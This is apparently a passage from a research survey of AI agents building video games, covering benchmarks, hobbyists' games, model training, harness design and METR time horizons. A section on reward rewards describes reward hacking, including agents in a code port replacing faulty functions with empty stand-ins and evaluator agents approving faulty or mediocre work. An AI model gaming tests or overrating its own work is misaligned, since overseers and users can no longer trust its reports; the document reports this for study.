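Other researchers have built tools for this work. *StoryBlender* (2026), which makes 3D storyboards, has a formatting step because downloaded models often use arbitrary coordinates and face different directions. *GS-Agent* (2026), which creates simulated physical worlds, searches two model libraries, then tries Meshy, and uses simple shapes if that fails. It calculates a model's size from its bounding box, the smallest upright box that contains the model. The box doesn't show which end of a kart is the front, so the system also needs a standard orientation. *SceneAgent* (2026) lets agents inspect thumbnails before choosing an object. The agents place everything in one coordinate system, and a separate program converts the result to each game engine's units.

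These systems mainly arrange scenes. In a game, a kart also has to turn, collide and respond to the player, and it can fail at all three even if it looks right in a still picture.

The researchers think Kimi K3's downloaded 3D models probably hurt its presentation score, because each came with its own scale and orientation. This is plausible, but GLM-5.3 used no downloaded models and scored almost 19 points lower on presentation than Kimi K3. Simple shapes at least match one another, which may be why the OpenAI models made better-looking games without outside art.

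### Menus are easier than controls

Flow scored higher than control in 86% of the games, and by a similar margin in every configuration. Astra, for example, averaged 4.07 for flow and 3.49 for control. The two scales aren't calibrated against each other, so the consistency of the difference is more meaningful than its size.

The researchers suggest that flow depends on menus, prompts and changes of screen, which are familiar from ordinary web development. In the kart race, for example, the Start button only has to open the race. A drift has to begin as soon as the player presses the key, the camera has to follow without hiding the next corner, and the player has to see when the tyres grip again. These parts can each pass their own test and still feel wrong together. About half of GLM-5.3's games scored below 3 for control, the level at which players have to guess what their action did.

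### Do agents forget what they are making?

A run of this length fills the agent's context several times, and each compaction could remove part of the original goal. To check for this, the researchers divided the logs of finished builds into quarters and sampled up to eight operations from each quarter, about 8% of all operations. AI reviewers then judged whether each sampled operation still served the task. The share that did, which the researchers call goal retention, was between 96% and 100% for all four configurations.

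On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's score was lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5%, and reached 96.2% in the last. Most of its violations concerned the way it worked, such as writing code when it should only have been planning. Excluding these violations raises its overall score from 96.1% to 99.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its first plan less closely near the end of large tasks, but nearly all the extra work still served the game, often because the scope had changed.

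Two reviews of the same operation agreed 92.3% of the time, but random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 86% of the time. The sample also includes only finished builds, so it would leave out the log of any agent that lost track of its goal so badly that its build never finished.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports much worse results for memory. Its experiment simulated a long project with 20 constraints and repeatedly summarised the conversation. 91% of the constraints survived one summary, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. The model continued with its default choices and didn't mention that anything was missing. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites a 2025 simulation of a vending-machine business in which even capable models could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens.

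The agents in *3D GameDev Arena* had better protection because their plan and progress record were in files they could reread after a compaction. But the two results also measure different things. If an agent forgets that the player can store only two boosters, it never writes that rule, but everything else it does still serves the kart race, so a reviewer finds no off-task operation. An agent can therefore have perfect goal retention and still leave out much of the specification, as GLM-5.3's scores of 100% for goal retention and 51.2 for function suggest.

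## Games that individuals made with the newest models

In autumn 2026, programmers and hobbyists published games they had made with two new models, Claude Opus 5.5 (released on 22 September) and Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November). SWE-Game, CEGame-Bench and 3D GameDev Arena tested neither model, so the game makers' accounts are useful early evidence, although most makers judged their own games.

### Asking for more fun

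In August, Simon Willison gave two agents the same prompt for a game about thieving raccoons. Claude Fable 5 made a game in which a single raccoon collects coins and fish in a back yard. GPT-5.6 Sol made something closer to a heist, in which the player rescues two other raccoons in a museum and the three stand on top of each other to steal a golden sardine. Sol took 52 minutes, and the tokens would have cost $23.28. But every raccoon had a huge black eyeball floating over its head. Willison notes that the agent had looked at screenshots during development and missed this. He asked it about the eyeballs, then told it to fix the problem.

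Sol's game was still dull after about 90 seconds of play. In September, Willison (2026) told an audience that people could still design a fun game and models couldn't.

Willison changed his mind within weeks. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes four browser games that he made without reading any of the code and enjoyed playing. He gives much of the credit to Opus 5.5.

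- *Tree Appreciator* took one prompt. Willison asked for a game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees, built with three.js (a library for 3D graphics in a browser), and told the model to think hard about making it fun and beautiful. After 3 hours and 7 minutes, he had a spot-the-difference game with music and achievements, and he asked for no changes.
- *Emberwick* began as a prototype for a fantasy role-playing game, with a village, companions and walls that turn transparent when the player enters a building. The prototype worked, so he asked for hills, basements joined by tunnels, and a cave with a sleeping troll.
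- *Battle Drones* is a strategy game in which armies of robots fight in real time. Two nearby devices can play against each other by exchanging sounds, an idea Willison had first tried in a small Pong-like game.

*Battle Drones* was boring at first. Willison then wrote, "This game isn't fun enough yet. Make it a LOT more fun." He didn't name a feature to add or a rule to change, so Opus 5.5 had to work out what was wrong. It spent 12 hours testing new features and rebalancing the game, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining. A strategy game probably suits this kind of work, because computer-controlled armies can fight each other many times without a human player.

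Models could already make something that looked like a game, but Willison hadn't expected them to make a fun one, so he calls October a turning point. He compares it to November 2025, when he found coding agents had become reliable enough for daily work. His impression is that GPT-6 Astra isn't quite as good at making fun games, though he says he hasn't studied this thoroughly.

Some of the improvement since August may come from how he used the models. He asked Opus 5.5 to make its game more fun, and it worked on that for 12 hours. He gave Sol less than an hour to make its game and didn't ask it to make the game more fun.

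### A child's game, built twice

Lex Toumbourou's nephew Aiden wanted a beat 'em up, a game in which heroes walk through each level fighting gangs of enemies. He had drawn twelve bosses, a vehicle and five heroes based on his family and their dog, and he had a rough story about rescuing a puppy.

In *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game*, Toumbourou (2026) describes finishing a first version of the game in June with Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and a ready-made template for side-scrolling games. It worked, but he didn't think it was worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. In November, he got early access to Fable 5.2, gave it one long prompt before going to bed and found a finished game in the morning. He says this version was a lot of fun.

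"One-shotted" means that nobody intervened between the prompt and the first finished version. The agent did not start from nothing, though. Toumbourou supplied

- scans of Aiden's drawings
- the June project, including some finished villains
- access to an image generator and a sound-effects generator
- the genre, two classic games to imitate and a request for up to four players with controllers
- permission to discard anything and start again

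The agent threw away most of the old code. It made about 175 images and 140 audio clips, and added cutscenes, crates to smash and an ending, none of which Toumbourou had requested. It also wrote a bot that played through all twelve stages in a browser, and checked screenshots for problems. This testing resembles the play-and-compare step in CEGame-Bench's Game Completion Boost, but the prompt didn't include instructions to do it.

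The family then played the game on a television. The four controllers worked, and the problems Toumbourou describes were mostly changes the players wanted. Aiden's older brother Owen wanted to smash the ground like the Hulk, and Aiden wanted the most powerful special attack. The players liked unlocking relatives best, so Toumbourou had the agent add grandparents, aunts and uncles. For each one, he supplied a few photos and a special move that Aiden or the relative had chosen.

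The two versions make an unusually good comparison because they share a design and the same child judged both, but the model wasn't the only difference. The November agent had Aiden's design plus five months of earlier work, no template, and a whole night to work. Its prompt also asked for one of the best games it could make. Giving Fable 5 the November prompt and the same files would show how much of the improvement came from the new model.

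### Two games made in 24 hours

The developer Shikhar made *Sumiro* in about a day with several AI tools. It's a 3D adventure in the style of Japanese ink painting, with puzzles, climbing and enemies. *Man creates playable 3D adventure game in just 24 hours using AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes his method, based on Shikhar's posts on X.

1. He generated a short video with Flux 3 Max to establish the style, the setting and the main character.
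2. He took screenshots from it and recreated the environment as 3D objects in Blender.
3. For the main character, he generated pictures from four sides with GPT Image, and another service, Tripo, turned them into a 3D model. Opus 5.5 helped to add the animation and the movement of the clothes.
4. He tested a simple prototype before building any full levels.
5. He generated up to eight pictures of each level, and the agents turned these into places the player can explore.
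6. He played the levels, reported bugs and had the agents fix them before he moved on.

Shikhar admitted that the music was weak because he had run out of time. Claude played the game in his demonstration video, and he said this was why the character moved a little stiffly. He published a second version three days later.

*Vesper Bay* had almost no human input. Its maker gave Claude Opus 5 a basic instruction to build an open-world game in the style of *Grand Theft Auto 6* and left it to work for 24 hours. According to the Russian games site Playground.ru, the game has a coastal city with several districts, traffic, pedestrians and weather. The player can walk around and drive cars, and the map and speedometer work. The textures are primitive, some objects float, and cars sometimes fly into the air or get stuck on a flat road.

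Shikhar would have reported a fault like flying cars after one drive. But *Sumiro* was also made with a newer model and several art tools, and its world is much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show how much his testing contributed.

Felix Rieseberg, a developer at Anthropic, gave Fable 5.2 a single prompt to make *Saltline*, a shooting game set in a rainy container port. The agent worked for eight hours and generated every shape, texture and sound in code, and the whole game fits in a 1.4 MB file. The current version also includes about two hours of Rieseberg's adjustments to the weapons, sound and pacing, according to ASCII.jp's *Fable 5.2凄すぎ！ コードだけで本格3Dゲームを生成、容量はわずか1.4MB* (2026). He also published the version without his adjustments, and comparing the two helps show what a person adds.

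The agent read 445 million tokens and wrote 2.7 million during its run, which would have cost about $550. Without caching, the tokens it read would alone have cost $3,560 at the list price of $8 per million (Willison, 2026).

### Who did what

| Game | Chose the tools | Supplied the design | Playtested | Decided it was finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tree Appreciator* | Willison | Willison in a few lines, Claude the rest | Willison, at the end | Claude, and Willison accepted it |
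| *Battle Drones* | Willison | Willison the genre and sound link, Claude the rebalancing | Claude and Willison | Willison, version by version |
| Aiden's game | Toumbourou, with some choices left to Claude | Aiden the characters and story, Claude much of the rest | Claude's bot, then the family | Claude the first version, the family later ones |
| *Sumiro* | Shikhar | Shikhar, with image and video generators | Shikhar, repeatedly | Shikhar, at his 24-hour deadline |
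| *Vesper Bay* | Its maker | Its maker the genre, Claude the rest | No person during the run | The 24-hour limit |

In every case, a person chose the main tools and the kind of game. The cases differed most in who tested the game and how often. Even CEGame-Bench's reference games came from engineers who directed coding agents for hours.

### Creating, repairing and improving a game

*GameXpert-Bench*, which researchers at Tencent and several universities released in August 2026, measures three parts of this process separately. The newest models it tests include Opus 5 and Fable 5.

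In the creation test, an agent gets a written brief and an empty folder and makes a browser game in a single session. Of the 97 briefs, 44 are for 3D games. The overall score is the average of four scores. Completeness measures whether the core features work. Richness measures extra features and content, using a checklist the researchers built from the extras that appeared in any model's version of the same game. Human evaluators rate the other two, visual quality and player experience, which includes how responsive and enjoyable the game feels.

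In the repair test, the researchers put 19 to 27 bugs into each of 50 working game levels. The agent attempts each level twice, once with a full list of the bugs and once with a list of only the matters of taste, such as odd art, and a note that there are more problems to find. A repair counts only if it fixes the bug and breaks nothing that worked before.

The main repair score gives credit for a task only if the agent fixes at least 90% of the bugs. For each whole percentage from 90% to 100%, the researchers calculate the share of tasks in which the agent fixed at least that percentage of the bugs, then average the 11 shares. An agent that fixes 19 of 20 bugs, or 95%, meets six of the 11 thresholds, so it scores about 55% on that task.

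In the improvement test, the agent starts with a working game and receives six requests in a row, one each about gameplay, levels, balance, art, interface and sound. After the first request, it continues from its own previous version. The test covers 17 games, for a total of 102 requests.

The table shows selected models. "Loss without list" is the drop, in percentage points, in the average share of bugs fixed when the agent has to find most of the bugs itself. All these repair results come from Claude Code.

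| Model | Creation | Player experience | Repair | Loss without list | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 94.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 33.7 | 8.4 | 89.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4 | 63.2 | 26.7 | 10.3 | 83.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6 | 56.4 | 10.3 | 30.5 | 59.9 |
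| Seed-2.1-pro | 48.7 | 44.8 | 8.1 | 15.3 | 35.9 |

Across all 15 models in the creation test, completeness averaged 77.5 and richness 46.1. Most models left out extras like the crates and cutscenes in Aiden's game. Opus 5 scored 22.4 points higher than Opus 4.8 on richness but 0.4 points higher on player experience, so the added content did little to improve how the games felt to play. Willison found much the same with the raccoon games.

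The improvement scores look high partly because of how the researchers weight the checks, so Opus 5's score of 94.0 doesn't mean it satisfied 94% of the requests. A check that models pass in a share p of attempts has a weight of p(1 − p)². A check that models pass half the time has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, while one they pass 90% of the time has a weight of 0.009. A check that no model passes has a weight of zero, so failing it doesn't lower a model's score.

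Averaged over the models, scores were lowest for balance (66.1) and level design (66.4) and highest for sound (82.0). Balance was also Opus 5's weakest area by far in the repair-free improvement test, at 80.8. Willison's *Battle Drones* improved through rebalancing, so Opus 5.5 may have made progress in its predecessor's weakest area.

### What a person adds

In the repair test, all 17 pairings of model and harness scored within about 13 points of each other when the agent got a list of every bug, compared with about 38 points without the list. Someone who plays the game and reports what's wrong therefore helps a weak model a lot and Opus 5 less. The test doesn't measure whether an agent would have noticed the raccoons' eyeballs, because even the shorter prompt mentions problems with the art.

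A person can also give an agent permission to make larger changes. Opus 4.8 found bugs in one game but dismissed them as intentional design, so its score fell from 100 with the list to 59.3 without it. GLM 5.2 noticed that an entire enemy system didn't work but left it alone because fixing it would go beyond "minimal changes". Toumbourou's prompt told the agent to start fresh where that made sense. A sentence like this can change how an agent works. Willison quotes Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2, which says that the model merged repeated code in about half of small test tasks when the prompt told it the code was its own, and in less than a tenth without that sentence.

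The researchers fixed all six requests in the improvement test in advance, so the test leaves out another part of the person's role, deciding what to ask for after people have played the game. Toumbourou didn't know unlocking relatives would be the best part of the game until the family played it. An agent could have tested every stage without learning that Aiden wanted his great-grandmother in the game.

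People disagree about how much guidance the agents need. Willison says his games took very little. But Lex Friedman's first prompt for his game *The Universe, Controlled* was about 1,000 words long and covered a small part of the game, and he has since written tens of thousands more words. Birchtree's *Software authorship*, which discusses Friedman's account, puts agents' ability to create software without significant human involvement at "close to zero".

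Much of the disagreement may come from how specific each maker's idea was. Willison had no detailed picture of *Tree Appreciator*, so many different games would have pleased him. Someone with a particular game in mind has to describe it and then every way the result differs from it. Aiden had a clear picture, but his drawings conveyed much of it.

People may also become more particular about a game once they can play it. In Future of Being Human's *I asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to create a video game*, an academic describes asking for a game inspired by their own research. Fable 5 set up five agents to propose designs and three more to judge them, then built the winning design. The academic and the model went on to make over 20 versions.

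Players can report problems and suggest features instead of the maker. In *Spawn*, an online world that players change by typing requests, agents develop the software themselves and release changes every hour. According to Willison, the founder says the tokens cost over $3 million a month. About 60% of the agents' work starts with an error, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request, so they depend heavily on people using the game.

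### Which games get published

In early August, *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI* (Kobsik, 2026) collected a shooter, a submarine game, a kart racer and several copies of *Minecraft*, each made from a single prompt to Opus 5. The collection shows that good results are possible, but not how often they happen, because people are more likely to publish a game that turned out well. If a thousand people tried such prompts and only 2% got something worth showing, there would still be 20 impressive games online.

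A single attempt can also succeed by luck. *GameXpert-Bench* ran the whole improvement test three times. GPT-5.6 Sol's score varied by 0.13 points, but MiniMax M3's varied by 34 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 36. In one case, MiniMax M3 left out a closing tag and the entire game became a blank page. Someone who tried that model once might have got a good game and published it, or got a broken one and given up on the model.

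The makers aren't neutral judges either. Rieseberg works for the company that makes the model, and Toumbourou had early access to it. Willison is more convincing because he also published his dull games and had publicly argued that models couldn't design fun ones. Aiden's delight matters because he was the client, but a stranger might care less about a game starring Aiden's family. None of these games has been through blind voting like that used in 3D GameDev Arena, but anyone can play them, so readers can judge for themselves.

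Of the five games in the table above, only *Vesper Bay* was made with a model that *GameXpert-Bench* tested. That model, Opus 5, had the benchmark's highest score for visual quality (80.4), yet the game's city looks crude, perhaps because an open world is much larger than the benchmark's games. For the other four games, the August scores are out of date and probably too low. Player experience scores barely changed between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so they give no reason to expect a sudden improvement in fun. Having the same evaluators rate games by Opus 5.5 would test Willison's claim directly.

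## How agents are trained and equipped to build games

The games that individuals made in autumn 2026 improved when new models came out, but a better model is only one way to get a better game. Developers can train a model, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. They can also keep the same model and improve the harness, or give the agent skills, which can hold instructions, code and past fixes. Most products combine all of these, so finding out what each contributes requires experiments that remove one part at a time.

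### Training a model on games

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran several such experiments in *OpenGame*. Their system makes 2D browser games with Phaser, a free JavaScript library, and includes their own model, GameCoder-27B. They made this model in three stages from Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights.

1. Reading. The model learned to predict the text of Phaser and other JavaScript games from GitHub, along with official documentation and tutorials.
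2. Imitation. An OpenAI model wrote requests, such as one for a platform-game character with a double jump, and a MiniMax model wrote solutions. GameCoder-27B learned to reproduce the solutions.
3. Reinforcement learning from execution. The model wrote small pieces of game code, and a program ran and tested them.

In the third stage, the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it has to write the code that makes the fox jump, and there are five tests. One checks that the fox leaves the ground when the player presses the key, and another that it can't jump again in mid-air. The numbers below are invented.

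- Attempt: The model writes four versions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
- Run: A program executes each version and applies the five tests.
- Score: Each version's reward is the share of tests it passes. The four rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, with an average of 0.45. The last version crashed.
- Update: Subtracting the average gives +0.55, +0.15, −0.25 and −0.45. The training program changes the weights so that the first two versions become more likely and the last two less likely.

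In a common form of the method, the change to the weights θ is proportional to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where x is the task, yᵢ is one version of the code, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes that version, and the ∇ term is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it. Jiang and colleagues don't specify their update rule, but their reward combines whether the code runs with the share of tests it passes.

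If all four versions had failed every test, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing. OpenAI's early Universe agents had this problem because they hardly ever earned a reward. A model that has first been trained to imitate a lot of game code will pass some tests when reinforcement learning starts.

The table shows what each stage added, with the rest of the system unchanged. Build health measures whether a game loads and runs without serious errors. Visual usability measures whether the screen shows something coherent that moves. Intent alignment is the weighted share of the user's requirements that a model judge marks as satisfied.

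| Training so far | Build health | Visual usability | Intent alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 62.8 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Reading | 63.2 | 54.7 | 50.6 |
| Reading and imitation | 63.5 | 55.7 | 52.5 |
| All three stages | 63.9 | 57.0 | 54.1 |

These gains are small. The scores are averages over 150 tasks with three runs each, but Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. Replacing GameCoder-27B with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, raised intent alignment from 54.1 to 65.1, more than twice the gain from all three stages combined.

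Reinforcement learning added only 0.4 points to build health, even though its reward came from running code, probably because it tested one file at a time. Jiang and colleagues say that generated games more often break because their files don't fit together, for example when a script refers to a picture by the wrong name. Training on single files gives a model no practice at connecting them.

### Rewarding code that runs and games that entertain

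A compiler checks code in seconds, uses almost no compute, and produces the same result every time. This suits reinforcement learning, which needs a score for a very large number of attempts. Enjoyment is much harder to score because somebody has to play a finished game for a while, and players disagree about what is fun. Each build in 3D GameDev Arena typically took hours, not counting the time needed to play it.

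A developer could use a model judge instead of players, but training would reward any work the judge wrongly rates highly. For instance, the Remote Labor Index's AI judge is overly generous, so a model trained on its scores might learn to produce attractive pictures even when the underlying 3D files are broken.

Researchers call this reward hacking. The model learns to pass the check without doing what the check is meant to test. Suppose a test puts the fox on a coin and checks that the score goes up by one. Code that adds a point but never removes the coin would pass, even though the player could keep scoring by standing still. The reward would not discourage such code, so training could make it more common. Agents can take similar shortcuts without further training, as in the Bun port, where they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins.

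*RSIGame* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 rounds in which an agent had edited a game. Checking that the game still built caught none of the failed edits, so a reward based only on building would have given them all full marks. Replaying the game caught 76.2% of the failed edits but also rejected 7.4% of the good ones.

They used the replays to choose training data for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer relative of the model behind GameCoder-27B. Of 4,003 attempts to improve a game, they kept the 2,013 where the replay showed that the edit worked and broke nothing. They added about 2,200 records of GPT-5.5 building games and 2,100 of its plans, then trained the model to imitate all of this. The training uses no reward, but the filter has a similar effect because it keeps failed attempts out of the training data.

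Training raised the model's average score on the GameCraft-Bench tasks in Godot from 37.1 to 48.2, without any later rounds of improvement. The trained model also used 0.57 million tokens per game instead of 6.41 million. When Wu and colleagues trained only on the records of games being built, the gains were uneven. Adding the plans and the confirmed improvements raised scores in all four categories.

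This is a much larger gain than GameCoder-27B's, perhaps because the records covered whole projects. But much of it probably reflects skill passed on to a smaller model from GPT-5.5, which scored 50.3 in the same test. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B judged the results, which is a weakness, although any bias towards its own style should have favoured the untrained model.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

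A harness can improve a model's games without further training. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) describes a harness he built at Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.5 plays three roles.

- The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids technical detail, because a mistake there would spread into everything built later.
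- The generator builds one feature at a time.
- The evaluator opens the running program in a browser, clicks through it as a user would and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets a list of faults and has to try again.

Before the generator writes code for a feature, the two agents agree on a written contract that defines when the feature is finished. The contract for the level editor had 27 criteria.

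Rajasekaran tested the harness on a one-sentence request for a program to make 2D retro games. The program had to include a level editor, a sprite editor, character behaviours and a mode for playing the games. He also gave the same request to a single agent.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | None beyond the request | 16 features in ten rounds of work |
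| Could he play a game? | No, the characters ignored all input | Yes, with faults |

The single agent's program looked fine until Rajasekaran tried to play. The characters appeared on the screen, but the code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was. The missing coin signal in the fox game was a smaller fault of the same kind. In the other version, he could move and jump, but his character overlapped with a platform it had landed on, and a wall in a level generated by the program's built-in AI was too high to get past.

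In Anthropic's experience, agents asked to check their own work praise it even when it is plainly mediocre. Using a separate agent as the evaluator doesn't solve this by itself, since it is also a language model and tends to be generous to work by language models. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults and then approved the work anyway. But Rajasekaran could read its logs, find the judgments he disagreed with and rewrite its instructions. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, and the evaluator's specific complaints then give the generator something to act on.

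This comparison is weak evidence because there was only one run of each kind, and the person who built the harness judged both. The harness also cost 22 times as much, so someone with $200 could have let the single agent keep working, or run it 22 times and kept the best result. The task was to build a program for making games, so the comparison doesn't show how well either approach would design a game.

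Rajasekaran later removed parts of the harness. He first cut too much at once to tell which parts had mattered, so he switched to removing one at a time. With the newer Opus 4.6, he dropped the division into rounds, and the generator still worked coherently for over two hours. Removing the planner made the results worse, because the generator attempted a smaller product. He kept the evaluator for a check at the end, but it was worth its cost only on work the model couldn't yet do reliably alone.

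For example, in a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. The evaluator was less helpful with the music because Claude can't hear.

A newer model can make part of the harness unnecessary. For example, Fable 5.2 wrote its own bot to test Aiden's game, though the prompt hadn't told it to.

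### Better organisation or just more work?

Wu and colleagues dealt with the budget problem by building RSIGame, a harness that starts from a finished game and improves it in rounds. One agent decides what to examine next, a second plays the game, a third edits it, and a fourth replays it to see whether the edit worked. The agents share a growing checklist of faults. A separate monitor keeps the best version so far, so a bad later edit can't ruin the game.

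Wu and colleagues compared RSIGame with Play2Code, an earlier system that alternates between playing a game and revising it. Both systems started from identical copies of the same games and could use up to 30 rounds, with 26 tool calls in each. On Godot games built by GPT-5.5, Play2Code raised the average score from 50.3 to 50.7, while RSIGame raised it to 64.5 and cost slightly less. This is good evidence that how the work is organised matters. Wu and colleagues think simpler loops fix the few situations they test and leave the rest of the game fragile, which would be a form of reward hacking by the harness.

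The advantage depends on the starting point, though. Starting from Phaser games written by the same model, Play2Code reached 55.1 and RSIGame 58.2. These games had weaker rules and content but better art, and Wu and colleagues suggest they had more obvious faults for Play2Code to find.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Game Creator*, tried to make games that play well, as well as work. Their harness has a designer, a builder, a player and a reviewer, and the model's weights stay fixed. The player agent writes small programs that play the game many times, instead of choosing each key press itself. In a kart race, one program might drive recklessly and another carefully. If both win every race, the game is probably too easy, and if neither ever finishes, something may be broken. The reviewer combines these results with screenshots and sends its criticism to the designer.

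The programs are fast, so they avoid the delay that makes language models poor at real-time games. But they can't get bored, and Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that how long a program plays doesn't show whether a person would be interested.

On 45 GameCraft-Bench tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.3 without the harness, 72.7 after one round with it, and 77.9 after three. Most of the gain came from the second and third rounds, but Chen, Wu and colleagues don't report what those rounds cost.

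The same paper lists results for another harness, Harness-of-Harness, which raised the older GPT-5.5's score from 49.6 to 71.5 in three rounds. If the experiments scored games the same way, the harness brought GPT-5.5 level with Astra working alone, and Astra, the stronger model, had less to gain from a harness.

A harness can easily get too much credit for an agent's results. On GameASG-Bench, which checks whether browser games meet their written requirements, Astra at its "high" reasoning setting completed 9 of 47 tasks by itself and 25 with the Recursive Game Creator harness. At the more expensive "ultra" setting, it completed 26 in ordinary Codex. Much of the harness's benefit may therefore have come from extra reasoning, which a user can get by changing one setting.

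The researchers had experts rate successive versions of the games to learn whether they became more enjoyable. From the first round to the third, the playability score rose from 1 to 7 out of 10, and average playing time rose from 1.5 to 12.4 minutes. These results are limited evidence of improvement because the researchers don't give the number of experts or compare the games with any made another way. The first version was also almost unplayable, which left plenty of room for improvement. The researchers didn't remove the player or the reviewer to see which one helped.

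### Templates, repair records and OpenAI's web-game skill

These harness loops improve only the game being built, and the next game starts from scratch. OpenGame also saves lessons from one game to the next in two kinds of file.

The first is a library of templates. It began as one bare project that wasn't specific to any kind of game. After each game, the agent adds code that has proved stable and safe to reuse. This eventually produced five families of templates: side-view games with gravity, games seen from above, grid games, games where waves of enemies follow a path, and games that consist mainly of menus or cards.

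For the fox game, the agent would ask whether the fox falls when there is no ground beneath it. It does, so the agent would copy the gravity template, which already handles starting the game, loading pictures and changing scenes. The template has marked places, called hooks, where the agent would add its own code, such as the code for what happens when the fox touches a coin.

The second file records repairs. Each entry lists an error's symptoms, its cause and a fix that worked. For example, a script might try to load a picture called "gold_coin" that is listed as "coin". Once the agent has solved this, it can look up the fix the next time. If the error keeps occurring, it becomes a check that the agent makes before running the game.

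Jiang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model.

| System | Build health | Visual usability | Intent alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OpenGame | 72.4 | 67.2 | 65.1 |
| Bare project instead of the template library | 65.4 | 59.2 | 56.3 |
| Fixed checklist instead of repair records | 66.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Neither the library nor the records | 60.5 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
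| Code written from scratch instead of in hooks | 62.3 | 57.6 | 53.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 58.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 |

Without its stored lessons, OpenGame was only slightly better than the same model working alone, and on intent alignment the difference was less than a point. With the lessons, it beat Cursor, a commercial coding tool running the same model, by about six points on each measure. Most of OpenGame's advantage therefore seems to come from these lessons. But Jiang and colleagues don't describe which games the lessons came from. If those games resembled the 150 test games, the lessons would look more general than they are.

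OpenAI has demonstrated a skill for building web games but has not measured its effect. The skill's instructions, reproduced in skills.sh's *Develop Web Game*, tell the agent to make one small change, act in the game, pause, look at the result and adjust. The game must also provide two functions for testing. One describes the game's current state as text, and the other moves time forward by an exact amount, so that the game waits while the model generates its next action. An agent could press the jump key, advance the fox game by half a second and read the fox's height before anything else happens. SkillsCat's *Develop Web Game* also includes a progress file that carries notes from one session to the next.

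With this skill and another for generating images, Codex made a racing game with eight maps from a single prompt. According to OpenAI, it used over 7 million tokens and tested the game by playing it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) then presented a second version of the racing game and a new diving game. GPT-5.3-Codex worked on these over millions of tokens, and its follow-up prompts were general ones that OpenAI had prepared in advance, such as "improve the game". In the diving game, the player explores reefs, collects fish and avoids hazards, according to TechSpot's *GPT 5.3 Codex, OpenAI's new agentic coding model, helped create itself*.

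People could play both games, so the demonstration shows that the model and skill together could produce them. But OpenAI published no version made without the skill, and no count of failed attempts. CEGame-Bench provides better evidence that such instructions help, because it tested the same models with and without its Game Completion Boost, which gives similar advice about playing and repairing.

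### Unfamiliar kinds of game

The gains from a harness can carry over to other models and engines. RSIGame improved the games made by all five models that Wu and colleagues tried in Godot, and all three they tried in Phaser, by 9 to 20 points.

It's less clear whether training carries over from one game engine to another. Wu and colleagues' trained model improved by about 5 points in Phaser and 11 in Godot, but its training records included both engines. A stricter test would be to train a model on Godot alone and then have it build a Phaser game.

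OpenGame did best on the genres its templates describe most fully. It scored 76.8 for intent alignment on platform games and 71.4 on top-down shooters, but 58.2 on strategy games and 52.6 on puzzles and menu-based games. Templates don't explain the whole gap, because Cursor also did worse on strategy games and puzzles. Jiang and colleagues point out that a broken rule in a puzzle often causes no error message, so the agent has nothing to look up in its repair records.

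OpenGame doesn't test a game outside the five families. Its instructions would make one difficult to build, since they tell the agent to design only with behaviours and hooks that the template already has. That rule prevents a lot of broken code. But if a client wanted original mechanics, as the client for Mega Merge did, the agent might drop them from the design document before writing any code.

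## How fast the ability is growing and what forecasters expect

Most of the game benchmarks appeared in 2026, so they can't show a long trend. Scores rose quickly on the broader benchmarks with repeated results. The best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, for example, doubled between June and September. The longest record comes from METR, which estimates an agent's time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human would take, beyond which the agent is more likely to fail than to succeed.

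### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

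P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever the value of β. Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 1. The agent would complete 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% of one-hour tasks and 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of 16-hour tasks.

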